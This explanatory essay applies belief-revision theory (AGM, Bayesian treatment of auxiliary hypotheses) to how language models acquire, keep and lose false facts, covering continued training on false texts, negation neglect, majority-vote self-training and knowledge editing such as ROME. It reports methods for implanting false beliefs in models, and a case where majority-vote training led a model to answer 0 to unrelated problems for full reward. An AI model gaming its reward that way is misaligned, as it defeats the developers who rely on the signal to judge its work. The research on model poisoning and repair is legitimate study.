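The lexicographic believer keeps the claim, accepts the survey and concludes that people have extraordinary eyes. After a later eye test, the believer corrects that mistake but is again wrong about the Wall's width. The last row is the same as the first, so the cycle can repeat forever. This believer accepts every true report when it arrives but never believes all the truths at once. If the training stopped, one survey and one eye test, in either order, would lead the believer back to the truth.

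The second round of training changes none of the lexicographic believer's beliefs, because it already held the claim, but it moves Wide Wall ahead of Truth in its ranking. After the eye test, the believer therefore wrongly settles on Wide Wall. Friedman and Halpern object on similar grounds to the supposedly uncontroversial principle that learning what one already believes changes nothing. Hearing a claim again can make the belief firmer, which affects how the believer resolves the next conflict.

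### Beliefs that evidence cannot overturn

Some theories protect a belief directly instead of re-teaching it after every piece of evidence. In David Makinson's screened revision (1997), the believer has a core of protected beliefs and rejects any new information that contradicts it. They accept information that is compatible with the core and revise their other beliefs to fit.

The believer's final beliefs depend on whether the evidence arrives in one article or in separate ones. Suppose the core contains the Great Wall claim, the geometry and the distance to the Moon. The believer reads that the Wall is 10 metres wide, accepts this and stops believing in the limit of eyesight. Next they read about the limit of eyesight, accept that and stop believing the Wall's width. But if a single article reports both facts, they reject the whole article because it contradicts the core.

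Sven Ove Hansson calls this family of theories non-prioritised revision, because new information gets no automatic priority over old beliefs. Another of these theories, selective revision, lets the believer accept only part of a report. For example, they might accept that Alan Bean said he saw no man-made object from the Moon, but not that none was visible.

Beliefs can also be protected to different degrees. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (Papadamos and Gierasimczuk, 2023) gives each belief a stubbornness number, roughly how many times contrary information must arrive before the believer responds to it. The paper proves that this makes revision strictly worse at finding the truth, even when all the information is true. If every belief has a stubbornness of two and each true observation arrives only once, the believer never changes any belief.

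If every true observation recurs endlessly, the evidence eventually overcomes any finite resistance to giving up the false claim. Continued training is more like infinite resistance, which the definition excludes.

### Which belief should take the blame

Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction follows from a group of assumptions. A failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all beliefs. Likewise, the astronauts' denial shows only that either the Wall isn't visible or they failed to see it or report it.

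Blaming an auxiliary belief is sometimes correct. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives an example of it succeeding and one of it failing. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and calculated where another one should be. Astronomers found Neptune there. Le Verrier later proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and several astronomers reported seeing it. But Vulcan doesn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong about Mercury's orbit, which general relativity later explained.

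Testing the auxiliary belief separately can sometimes settle the matter. In the 1920s, two laboratories disagreed about whether certain atoms emitted charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen and Ernest Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been emitted. This was a reason to distrust them regardless of who was right about the atoms. A believer who distrusts the astronauts only because they contradict the Great Wall claim has no such independent reason.

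### The astronauts' report in probabilities

When witnesses contradict a claim, Bayes' rule determines how much to doubt the claim and how much to doubt the witnesses. Suppose two people each think there is a 0.90 probability that the astronauts are reliable, independent of whether the claim is true. If the astronauts are reliable, the chance that they report "not visible" is 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. If they are unreliable, it is 0.5 either way. Before hearing the report, one person is well informed and gives the claim a probability of 0.01, while the other has learned the falsehood and gives it 0.999.

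The astronauts report that the Wall is not visible. For the person who has learned the falsehood, there are four possibilities:

| Possibility | Prior × chance of the report | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, astronauts reliable | 0.999 × 0.90 × 0.01 | 0.00899 |
| Claim true, astronauts unreliable | 0.999 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.04995 |
| Claim false, astronauts reliable | 0.001 × 0.90 × 0.99 | 0.00089 |
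| Claim false, astronauts unreliable | 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.00005 |

The products add up to 0.05988, and dividing by this total gives a new probability of 0.17 that the astronauts are reliable and 0.98 that the claim is true. For the informed person, the same calculation raises trust in the astronauts from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers the probability of the claim from 0.01 to 0.0006. Both people heard the same report and followed the same rule, but the informed person now trusts the astronauts more, while the other person hardly trusts them.

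The loss of trust also affects beliefs unrelated to the Wall. Apollo astronauts also said that moon dust smelled like spent gunpowder. Suppose both people would have given this a probability of 0.5 without the astronauts' word, and a reliable astronaut is right about smells 99% of the time. With trust at 0.90, both people give the gunpowder smell a probability of 0.94. After the report about the Wall, this rises to 0.96 for the informed person and falls to 0.58 for the other, even though the other person has learned nothing new about moon dust.

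These numbers are consistent with the entrenchment account. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, treat degrees of disbelief as orders of magnitude of probability, so a probability of about 1 in 10 has rank 1, about 1 in 100 has rank 2, and so on. The possibility that the astronauts are unreliable has rank 1, that they are reliable but made a mistake has rank 2, and that the claim is false has rank 3. The believer accepts the lowest-ranked explanation, that the astronauts are unreliable.

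Michael Strevens derived a simpler formula in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). He argues there that the standard Bayesian solution to the Duhem–Quine problem begs the question against people who think it has none. His alternative applies when the evidence rules out the combination of claim and auxiliary and has no other effect. If h is the claim, a the auxiliary belief and d the evidence, then

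P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

The claim's probability falls less when the claim was held more firmly beforehand, and more when the auxiliary was. If the claim starts at 0.999 and trust at 0.90, the claim falls only to 0.990, while trust falls to 0.009. Trust ends up much lower than 0.17 because the simplification doesn't allow reliable astronauts to make honest mistakes. It also means that trust can never rise, even when a witness is right.

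Gershman uses Strevens's formula to argue that people who resist contrary evidence may be reasoning correctly from their other beliefs. The argument also assumes that people expect only a few of the possible auxiliary explanations to be likely, and that each explanation makes the evidence nearly certain. He cites experiments suggesting that people do reason this way, but says it is unresolved whether they are rational in this sense. Motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them, could explain many of the same findings.

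The second assumption makes a large difference once more astronauts report. In the example above, unreliable astronauts answer at random, and random answers rarely agree. If further astronauts independently report "not visible", the probability of the claim falls to 0.97 after two reports and 0.78 after five. After seven it is 0.48, and trust has recovered to 0.52. A modest amount of consistent evidence therefore greatly weakens a very firm belief in the falsehood.

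If the believer instead thinks that unreliable astronauts would all deny seeing the Wall because NASA told them to, the believer's confidence in the claim stays at about 0.99 no matter how many astronauts deny seeing it. Gershman describes tobacco and fossil fuel industry campaigns that worked similarly, by undermining trust in a whole field of research instead of disputing each finding.

Continued training has a comparable effect without any conspiracy theory. Suppose again that unreliable astronauts answer at random, but after each report the developer trains the claim back up to 0.999. Goldszmidt and Pearl distinguish evidence that shifts a belief by a given amount from an instruction that fixes its final strength, "all things considered". The retraining is the second kind. If it doesn't change the believer's views about what would follow if the claim were true or false, trust falls from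 0.90 to 0.15 after the first report and retraining, then to 0.005, then to 0.001. Belief in the gunpowder smell drops back to about 0.50, where it would be if the astronauts had never mentioned it. Without the retraining, the same reports would eventually have restored trust.

### Whether revision reaches the truth

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, says on his web page that nobody had asked whether the proposed rules for rational belief revision are good at finding true beliefs. In work from the late 1990s, he found that strict versions of minimal change lead to what he called inductive amnesia, in which a believer can learn to predict the future only by forgetting the past. His believer observes outcomes one at a time and without error, so bad data can't be the cause.

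*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) compares natural and lexicographic revision with conditioning, which permanently deletes every world that conflicts with the new information. A method solves a problem if the believer permanently settles on the actual world after finitely many observations. A method is universal if, given a suitable starting order, it can solve every problem that at least one method can solve.

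Their main theorems assume that every observation is true and that every true observation eventually arrives. Under those conditions, conditioning and lexicographic revision are both universal. However, some problems require an unusual starting order with an endless series of more and more plausible worlds and no most plausible one.

Natural revision is not universal even with perfect information. Suppose a wall has towers, gates or both, and the believer can observe that there are towers or that there are gates, but not that either is absent. If "both" starts as less plausible than the other two possibilities, seeing towers makes "only towers" most plausible and seeing gates makes "only gates" most plausible, so the believer never concludes that the wall has both. If "both" starts at least as plausible as one of the others, the believer can't settle on that other possibility when it is true.

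In practice, natural revision still often works. In simulations by Papadamos and Gierasimczuk with about five worlds and only true observations, it found the actual world in 77% to 82% of cases, compared with 94% to 98% for conditioning and 97% to 99% for lexicographic revision. They generated the problems at random, and some may have had no solution.

Baltag and colleagues also consider false observations. They assume that the negation of anything observable is also observable, that every true observation still arrives, that there are only finitely many errors, and that a later observation corrects each one. Lexicographic revision is universal under these conditions, but conditioning isn't, because a single false observation can permanently delete the actual world.

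Their argument against natural revision in this setting has a gap, because the believer in its four-world counterexample is supposed to be able to observe negations, but the list of possible observations doesn't contain any. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, prove that natural revision succeeds on true observations when negations are observable and there are finitely many worlds. They add that some of their positive results fail when observations can be wrong.

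An error can do lasting harm. Suppose a wall has both towers and gates, and the believer starts with no opinion. They first hear "no towers", which is false, then "gates", and from then on only "towers". Under natural revision, they stop believing in the gates when they accept the correction about towers, because they had come to believe in gates only in the worlds without towers. Under lexicographic revision, they end up believing in both.

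None of these theorems covers a claim that the developer keeps teaching, because the results for false observations allow only finitely many errors and this one recurs infinitely often. The cycle between the wide Wall and the sharp eyes shows that lexicographic revision, the most robust of the three methods, can fail to settle on the truth in this case.

### What comes back when the claim goes

The developer could later try to undo the damage by contraction, which removes the claim without adding any beliefs. The believer has already given up the belief that the Wall is 10 metres wide, so contraction can't restore it. It might not even remove the false width of 112 kilometres, since the Wall could be that wide and still be invisible for some other reason. If the believer held the false width only as a consequence of the claim, contraction does remove it, but leaves the believer with no view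 about the width.

Teaching the believer that the claim is false can work better. Darwiche and Pearl's second condition implies that someone who learns a claim and then immediately learns its negation ends up with the beliefs they would have had from learning only the negation. Someone who used to know that the Wall is invisible would get all their old beliefs back. Baltag and colleagues prove that, under lexicographic revision, the correction cancels the whole effect of the original error even if other information arrives in between.

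Critics object that this kind of correction erases too much. Suppose someone learns from a document, as a single piece of information, that the Wall is visible from the Moon and that its builders used sticky rice in the mortar. The part about the rice is true, but if the person then learns that the Wall isn't visible from the Moon, the condition requires them to forget about the rice as well, unless they already knew about it.

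The correction can also erase too little, because it cancels only the claim it contradicts. Documents that assume a falsehood often assert its consequences too. Suppose the believer separately read that the astronauts were careless observers. Learning that the Wall is invisible doesn't contradict this, so the believer will still think the astronauts were probably careless. The developer would have to find and correct that belief as well.

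In the probabilistic example, recovery depends on what the believer remembers. Suppose the person ended up with belief in the claim at 0.98 and trust at 0.17, and the developer then lowers belief in the claim to 0.01. If the person still remembers how trust depended on the claim, trust returns to 0.94 at once, because an astronaut who denied seeing the Wall is probably reliable if the Wall can't be seen. If they remember only the two numbers, trust stays at 0.17 and belief in the gunpowder smell stays at 0.58. It would then take six more correct reports about the Wall to bring trust back above 0.90.

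Experiments that implant a false fact and then correct it could show which of these describes a language model. The formal theory suggests that they should test the model's related beliefs as well as the claim itself. If an experimenter asks only whether the model has stopped affirming the claim, a model that has fully recovered will get the same score as one that still distrusts the astronauts.

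## A simulated society of authors: how a popular claim becomes a firmly held one

AGM needs a ranking of beliefs but doesn't specify where the ranking comes from. For a language model, an obvious guess is that the ranking follows popularity, so the more often the training text asserts a claim, the more firmly the model holds it. This is hard to check on an ordinary model, because nobody knows how many of the people who wrote its training text believed a given claim. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, avoided this problem by using simulated authors whose beliefs were known.

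### The society and its texts

Each simulated author ranks some or all of 200 items, which Betz and Richardson suggest thinking of as tennis players ranked by height. The simulated authors write in a tiny artificial language in which they can only say that one player is taller or shorter than another. Since each author has a single ranking, their beliefs are consistent and deductively closed. They have no opinion about players missing from their ranking.

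The authors write only what they believe, and they often give arguments, such as "player 2 is taller than player 1, and player 9 is shorter than player 1, so player 2 is taller than player 9." In half of the societies, they can only compare players fairly close together in their ranking, so the reader has to infer the other comparisons.

Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each society produced 101,000 texts, split equally among its authors, and they trained a separate language model from scratch on each society's texts. To measure how strongly a model believed that player 2 is taller than player 9, they blanked out "taller" and took the probability the model gave to that word. They compared this with the sentence's vote ratio, the share of authors who assert it. An author who has no opinion, or can't express it, counts as half a vote.

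A model's confidence follows a claim's popularity fairly well, but only on questions where most authors take a side. When more than two-thirds of the authors had an opinion they could express, the models' confidence typically differed from the vote ratio by 0.10 to 0.15 (root-mean-square). When no author had one, the vote ratio was 0.5 by definition, and the models' confidence typically differed from it by 0.34 to 0.44. Some of the models' strong opinions on these questions may be inferences from what the authors did write.

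### How consistent authors produce an inconsistent model

Following the majority on each sentence can lead to a contradiction even if every author is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three authors agree about geometry and the distance to the Moon, but disagree about the Great Wall:

| Author | The Wall is visible from the Moon | The Wall is about 10 metres wide | The eye can't make out a 10-metre strip from the Moon |
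|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No, it is much wider | Yes |
| Third | Yes | Yes | No, eyes are much sharper |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first author is right. The other two believe the popular falsehood, and each reconciles it with the evidence differently. A model that follows the majority on each sentence accepts all three, although no author does and they can't all be true. The dilemma needs at least three sentences that conflict only when taken together, because two sentences that contradict each other can't both have a majority.

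Betz and Richardson looked for the same pattern in heights, where a model might hold that A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and C is taller than A. They counted a contradiction whenever the two lowest of the three confidences added up to more than 1, and used the excess to measure how serious it was. In the Great Wall example, the excess is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1, or 1/3. Some models failed this test on up to one trio in five.

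Models failed more often when their authors' vote ratios did, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that vote counting causes the contradictions, since they see no other explanation. But that correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so something else probably contributes.

Their test is also stricter than probability theory. Someone who knows that one of the three authors is right, but has no idea which, should be 2/3 confident in each sentence, and those confidences are coherent. The contradiction appears when this person has to answer yes or no to each question and picks the likelier answer every time.

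### Self-training by drawing conclusions

In the second half of the experiment, the models trained on their own writing. Each of the 600 training steps worked as follows:

1. The program picked 200 sentences that the model strongly believed.
2. The model wrote five texts starting from each one.
3. The program discarded malformed sentences. It kept only texts with at least six good sentences, and of these only the ones to which the model gave the highest scores (the top 15%).
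4. It blanked out "taller" or "shorter" in the remaining sentences and trained the model to restore the missing word.

The procedure works without a step that checks for contradictions because the models had learned to argue as well as to repeat opinions. A model that starts from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" tends to continue with "A is taller than C", even if it would give that sentence a low probability when asked directly. Training the model on this text then raises that probability.

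In societies of 15 authors with diverse opinions and limited comparisons, the share of trios that failed the test fell from about 15% to less than 4%, and the remaining contradictions were milder. Training on more of the authors' texts did not produce a comparable improvement, so the gain came from the models' own inferences. The models' beliefs changed most at the start and then settled. Many models first became much less confident, then gradually more confident, and some ended up with more definite opinions than the authors' votes supported.

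### Whether a majority falsehood survives

This experiment can't show whether self-training moves a model towards the truth, because there is no fact about which player is taller. Betz and Richardson propose adding such a fact in future work. The Great Wall example gives a prediction if we assume that the model resolves each contradiction by giving up the sentence with the least support. This is plausible, since the procedure starts from the model's strong beliefs, but they didn't measure whether the model does this.

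Suppose there are ten authors, and six of them believe that the Wall is visible from the Moon. The four who know better always make up the same camp, but the six believers can divide in different ways:

| Truth / wide Wall / sharp eyes | Votes for "visible" | Votes for "10 metres wide" | Votes for the limit of eyesight | Sentence given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 3 / 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | "Visible" |
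| 4 / 5 / 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | "10 metres wide" |

In the first society, consistency removes the falsehood even though most authors believe it. In the second, the falsehood is no more popular, but the model keeps it and concludes that the Wall is enormously wide.

This is because each camp rejects exactly one of the three sentences, so the sentence the largest camp rejects has the least support. Giving it up leaves the model with that camp's view. A majority falsehood therefore survives if enough of its believers agree on how to explain away the evidence. This fits Krestnikov's results with small models, which mildly preferred correct solutions when the errors were random, but mostly didn't when the errors followed a single consistent false rule. It also suggests that a textbook does more harm if it supplies a standard excuse for the contrary evidence along with the myth.

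### How much repetition it takes

Betz and Richardson trained their models from scratch on the simulated authors' texts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied models that could already answer correctly. They took 52 questions, such as what hockey players call the rubber object they hit, and paired each correct answer (puck) with a plausible false one (ball). They then continued training four of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts that asserted one answer or the other in styles such as news reports and forum posts.

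When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for everything from 50% upwards, but its detailed results contradict this. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. With equal numbers of true and false texts, between a third and a half of the answers were correct. That is close to what vote counting predicts, perhaps with a small advantage for what the models had learned originally.

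Individual preferences stayed stable for a long time and then flipped abruptly. When all the texts were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the internal state at each layer into a provisional answer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answers began to outscore the correct ones mainly in layers 25 to 36. At the last layer, their raw scores were higher by an average of 7.3 when all the texts were false, 4.5 when 90% were false and 1.5 when 50% were false. When 10% were false, the correct answers still scored higher. The timing varied between questions, and the model started to confuse zebras with okapis as early as layer 9.

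Churina and colleagues also tried to reverse the change by patching. They ran the same question through the original model, copied its internal state at one layer into the retrained model, and let the retrained model finish. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching helped less the more strongly the retrained model preferred the false answer (a correlation of −0.74 in the 3-billion-parameter model). Patching shows where the change takes effect, but it isn't evidence that the retrained model still holds the truth, because the copied state comes from a model that never saw the false texts.

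The false answers also came with other false claims. Early in training, a model that had learned the wrong atomic number for helium generated the claim that helium has four protons to support it. Later, the false answers remained, but the explanations broke down into repetitive fragments. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning also fell sharply, while similar training on true texts lowered them only modestly.

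### When a denial counts as support

A vote ratio counts an author who denies a claim as a vote against it, but training doesn't always treat denials that way. In *Negation Neglect*, the documents about Ed Sheeran's invented Olympic victory repeatedly warned that the story was false, but the warnings made very little difference. Across all the invented claims, the average belief rate was 88.6% with warnings and 92.4% without. Mayne and colleagues measured belief with 50 questions per claim, some of which check that the model isn't just repeating a phrase.

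Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help either, and neither did calling the claim fiction or giving it a 3% probability of being true. Naming the real winner reduced the belief rate to 39.9%. Denial worked when it was inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". Mayne and colleagues tested this on two claims and measured belief rates of 0% and 7%.

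One experiment partly explains this. The researchers trained a model on documents with warnings about a supposed eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, together with sample answers that denied the eruption. The model learned to deny it, and predicted the documents just as well as a model that believed the eruption had happened. But when the researchers continued training on the documents alone, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. A model can therefore learn such documents without believing the claim, but ordinary training pushes it towards belief.

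A claim's popularity in the training text is therefore different from its popularity among the people who wrote the text. A long description of how the Great Wall looks from the Moon, followed by a warning that the story is a myth, could make a model more likely to believe the story. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary pretraining, where a model is trained on many kinds of documents about the same subject. Models treat Harry Potter as fictional, for instance, even though nothing in the novels identifies him that way.

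### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Developers can also train a model on the popularity of its own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the basic procedure. The model generates several solutions to a problem, a program finds the most common final answer, and training rewards the solutions that reached it, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning when the training problems are the same ones the developer wants the model to do well on. The procedure compares answers to a single question, unlike methods that check different statements against each other.

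He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how this changes p, the probability of the most common answer. If one round of training ran to completion, it would multiply the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result, and neither proof depends on whether the answer is true.

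Taking more samples doesn't help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for questions with two possible answers. If a model is right 70% of the time, the majority of 65 samples is right at least 99.4% of the time, but if the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority is wrong at least that often. Both cases produce confident agreement, so a developer generally can't tell them apart without other information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities are more common on harder problems.

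In experiments, this kind of training usually improves average accuracy at first. He et al. found that it initially performed as well as training on the correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with their most stable settings. In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model learned to answer 0 to unrelated science problems. In one case it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its samples agreed.

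Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual mathematics problems through training. They found that 21.6% of problems got worse and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. On many problems that ended badly, the correct answer won the vote early, but then a wrong one took over and rarely lost its lead again. So a false answer doesn't need to be the most popular one at the start to take over.

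The size of the damage is uncertain, however. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, Lin and colleagues report that 53.8% of the problems in one benchmark got worse, by an average of 63 percentage points, and that 0.2% were newly learned. Yet average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. That would require the remaining problems to improve by about 90 points on average, which is incompatible with only 0.2% being newly learned. The damage was also much smaller in stronger models. For Qwen3-4B, only 0.8% of the same problems got worse.

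Wrong majorities can also correct themselves. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a model for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems that it hadn't trained on. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them, and training corrected 13 of those, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would explain. They attribute this to each step combining hundreds of problems and changing weights that all of them share. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer, so the other problems can outweigh a wrong label.

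This works only if the errors are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed 20% of the correct rewards, the average direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed 20% according to a shared rule, which penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine similarity with the correct update fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. With about 31% reversed by this rule, the similarity was slightly negative.

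Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority-vote training to fail on widely shared misconceptions, but they didn't test any. All the detailed evidence here comes from mathematics and science problems, where wrong answers are often slips rather than myths. If their explanation is right, an isolated myth might be easy to correct, but one that has affected a model's answers to many related questions would be much harder.

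### Is popularity a form of entrenchment?

Popularity can't be an entrenchment ranking in the full AGM sense, because AGM requires "p and q" to be exactly as entrenched as whichever of p and q is less entrenched. In the three-author example, two authors believe that the Wall is narrow and two believe in the limit of eyesight, but only one believes both. Vote ratios could still set the entrenchment levels for a short list of basic beliefs, and a rule such as Williams's could then rank the rest.

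Nobody has tested whether they do. Entrenchment determines which belief a believer gives up in a conflict, but Betz and Richardson measured only the models' confidence and the number of contradictions that remained. The same experiment could settle the question if someone checked, for each contradictory trio, whether self-training removed the sentence with the lowest vote ratio more often than the other two.

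Some evidence weighs against a simple link between repetition and entrenchment. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones after the same exposure to false texts. If frequent repetition in the original training had made the common facts more entrenched, they should have shifted less. However, the strongest false preferences were the hardest to reverse by patching, so firmness seems to matter however the model acquired it.

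Majority-vote training could also erase the differences in popularity that a revision would depend on. In the society where six of ten authors believe that the Wall is visible, seven believe each of the two facts that refute it. A model with matching confidences of 60%, 70% and 70% would drop the falsehood if it gave up its weakest belief. But if the developer first rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority answer on each question separately, all three confidences should in theory rise towards 100%. The model would then firmly believe three claims that can't all be true, and could no longer pick out the false one by its lower confidence.

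## Moving Rome to France: what a single edited fact changes and leaves unchanged

The usual knowledge-editing methods edit a model to adopt one new fact and try to leave everything else unchanged. They don't penalise the model for contradicting the new fact, so edited models show how a falsehood affects related beliefs when there is almost no consistency pressure.

Suppose a developer edits a model to believe that Rome is in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses this as an example of an edit with a large ripple effect, meaning that many other facts would change with it. For instance, the Colosseum would also be in France, and people in Rome would speak a different language. Giving the musician Prince an extra sibling would have a much smaller ripple effect.

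### What follows if Rome is in France

If Rome is in France, it follows directly that the Trevi Fountain is too, and that Rome, which has more inhabitants than Paris, is the largest French city. The edit should not change the facts that Rome lies on the Tiber, Milan is in Italy and Paris is the capital of France.

Italy's capital is harder, because these three claims can't all be true:

- Rome is in France.
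- Rome is the capital of Italy.
- A country's capital lies within its borders.

The edit settles where Rome is, so the believer has to give up one of the other two claims. The general rule is probably more entrenched than the single fact, so the believer would probably give up the claim that Rome is the capital. Milan, Turin and Florence are all plausible replacements. The edit also leaves Rome's history open. France may have annexed Rome last year, or Rome may always have been French, in which case Caesar's conquest of Gaul needs a new explanation.

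Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. Simply denying a fact can raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister could live in many other places.

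The problem is worst for extreme edits, such as making a model believe the Moon is made of cheese. Hase and colleagues want developers to be able to change even a model's most central beliefs, and an absurd edit would be a good test of that. But the new belief has to be reconciled with the Apollo samples. Perhaps NASA swapped them, the astronauts never went, or the Moon has a rocky crust over the cheese. Each explanation gives up a different auxiliary belief, and nobody knows how firmly a model holds any of them, so an experimenter can't write down the right answers for the edited model.

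Missing context also makes it hard to tell what else should change after an edit. An edit usually consists of only a prompt and an answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London". Someone who heard this from a friend would consider who was speaking and why. It could be a joke, a line from a novel or news that the tower had been moved, and each would have different implications. Hase and colleagues add that a model should resist some changes, such as false claims from an untrustworthy user, but the usual evaluations count all resistance as failure.

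### How an editing method changes one fact

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual account of how a model recalls facts. In this account, the name "Rome" produces a pattern that works like a key. The feed-forward weights turn this key into a value, which carries information such as "Italy" to the later layers that produce the answer.

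The most studied editing methods, known as locate-then-edit, change what the key retrieves. One of the earliest is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which has nothing to do with the city. In outline, such a method works like this:

1. Find where the fact is. In causal tracing, researchers replace the hidden states at different layers and measure how much the answer changes. The most influential state is usually at the last token of the subject, in one of the middle layers.
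2. Find a new value, m, that would make the model complete "Rome is in the country of" with "France".
3. Change the weight matrix W so that the key for Rome, k, produces m instead of the old value.

The smallest change to W that achieves the last step is

Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

The same change also affects every other key k′ that overlaps with k. The value for k′ shifts by

Δk′ = (m − Wk) × (k·k′) / (k·k)

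If the two keys are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the other fact gets 60% of the push that moved Rome towards France. It gets none if the keys are at right angles. The formula doesn't include logical consequence, so the Colosseum stays in Italy if its key barely overlaps with the key for "Rome", and Milan drifts towards France if its key overlaps a lot.

Real methods do more than this to protect other facts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general objective, which includes a second term that penalises changes to a sample of other facts. AlphaEdit, a more recent method, allows only changes that have no effect on the keys in its sample. But this protects facts even when they ought to change. For example, if the Colosseum is in the sample, AlphaEdit protects the belief that it is in Italy.

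A model could still work out the consequence while answering, by recalling that the Colosseum is in Rome and then looking up Rome. This is hard if the question never mentions Rome, because the model has to retrieve the city internally and use it as a key before reaching the edited layer. That probably explains some of the failures that follow.

MEND trains a second network to convert an ordinary training step into a more local one. Some methods store new facts in additional weights, and others keep them as text outside the model and retrieve the relevant ones for each question.

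### The RippleEdits benchmark

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits from Wikidata, with hand-written rules for 54 types of relation. It has six kinds of test. Here they are with examples about Rome, except for preservation, which applies only where a question can have several correct answers:

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | What is the official language of Rome? | French |
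| Compositionality I | What is the capital of the country that Rome is in? | Paris |
| Compositionality II | Which country is the Colosseum's city in? | France |
| Subject aliasing | Which country is the Eternal City in? | France |
| Relation specificity | Which river runs through Rome? | The Tiber, as before |
| Preservation | After Prince gains a sibling, who is another of his siblings? | Tyka Nelson, as before |

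The paper's abstract gives the size as 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are facts that had recently entered Wikidata. The other 2,000 are false, each with a random wrong answer of the right type, and half of them concern popular subjects. The subsets average between 19 and 27 test questions per edit.

Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT (a version of ROME for many edits at once) on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits where the model had learned the new fact itself, and only questions where the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. They also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three subsets.

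| Test | MEND, GPT-2 | ROME, GPT-2 | MEMIT, GPT-2 | Fact in prompt, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 44.4 |
| Compositionality I | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 89.8 |
| Compositionality II | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 | 82.2 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 |

GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than this version of GPT-2, so the last column isn't a fair comparison of methods. But on the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prompt still scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. Every method scored at least 86.8% on subject aliasing.

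Popular subjects, which would include the city of Rome, have more facts connected to them, and the consequences of editing those subjects were harder to get right. The editing method ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, but only 5.5% for popular ones.

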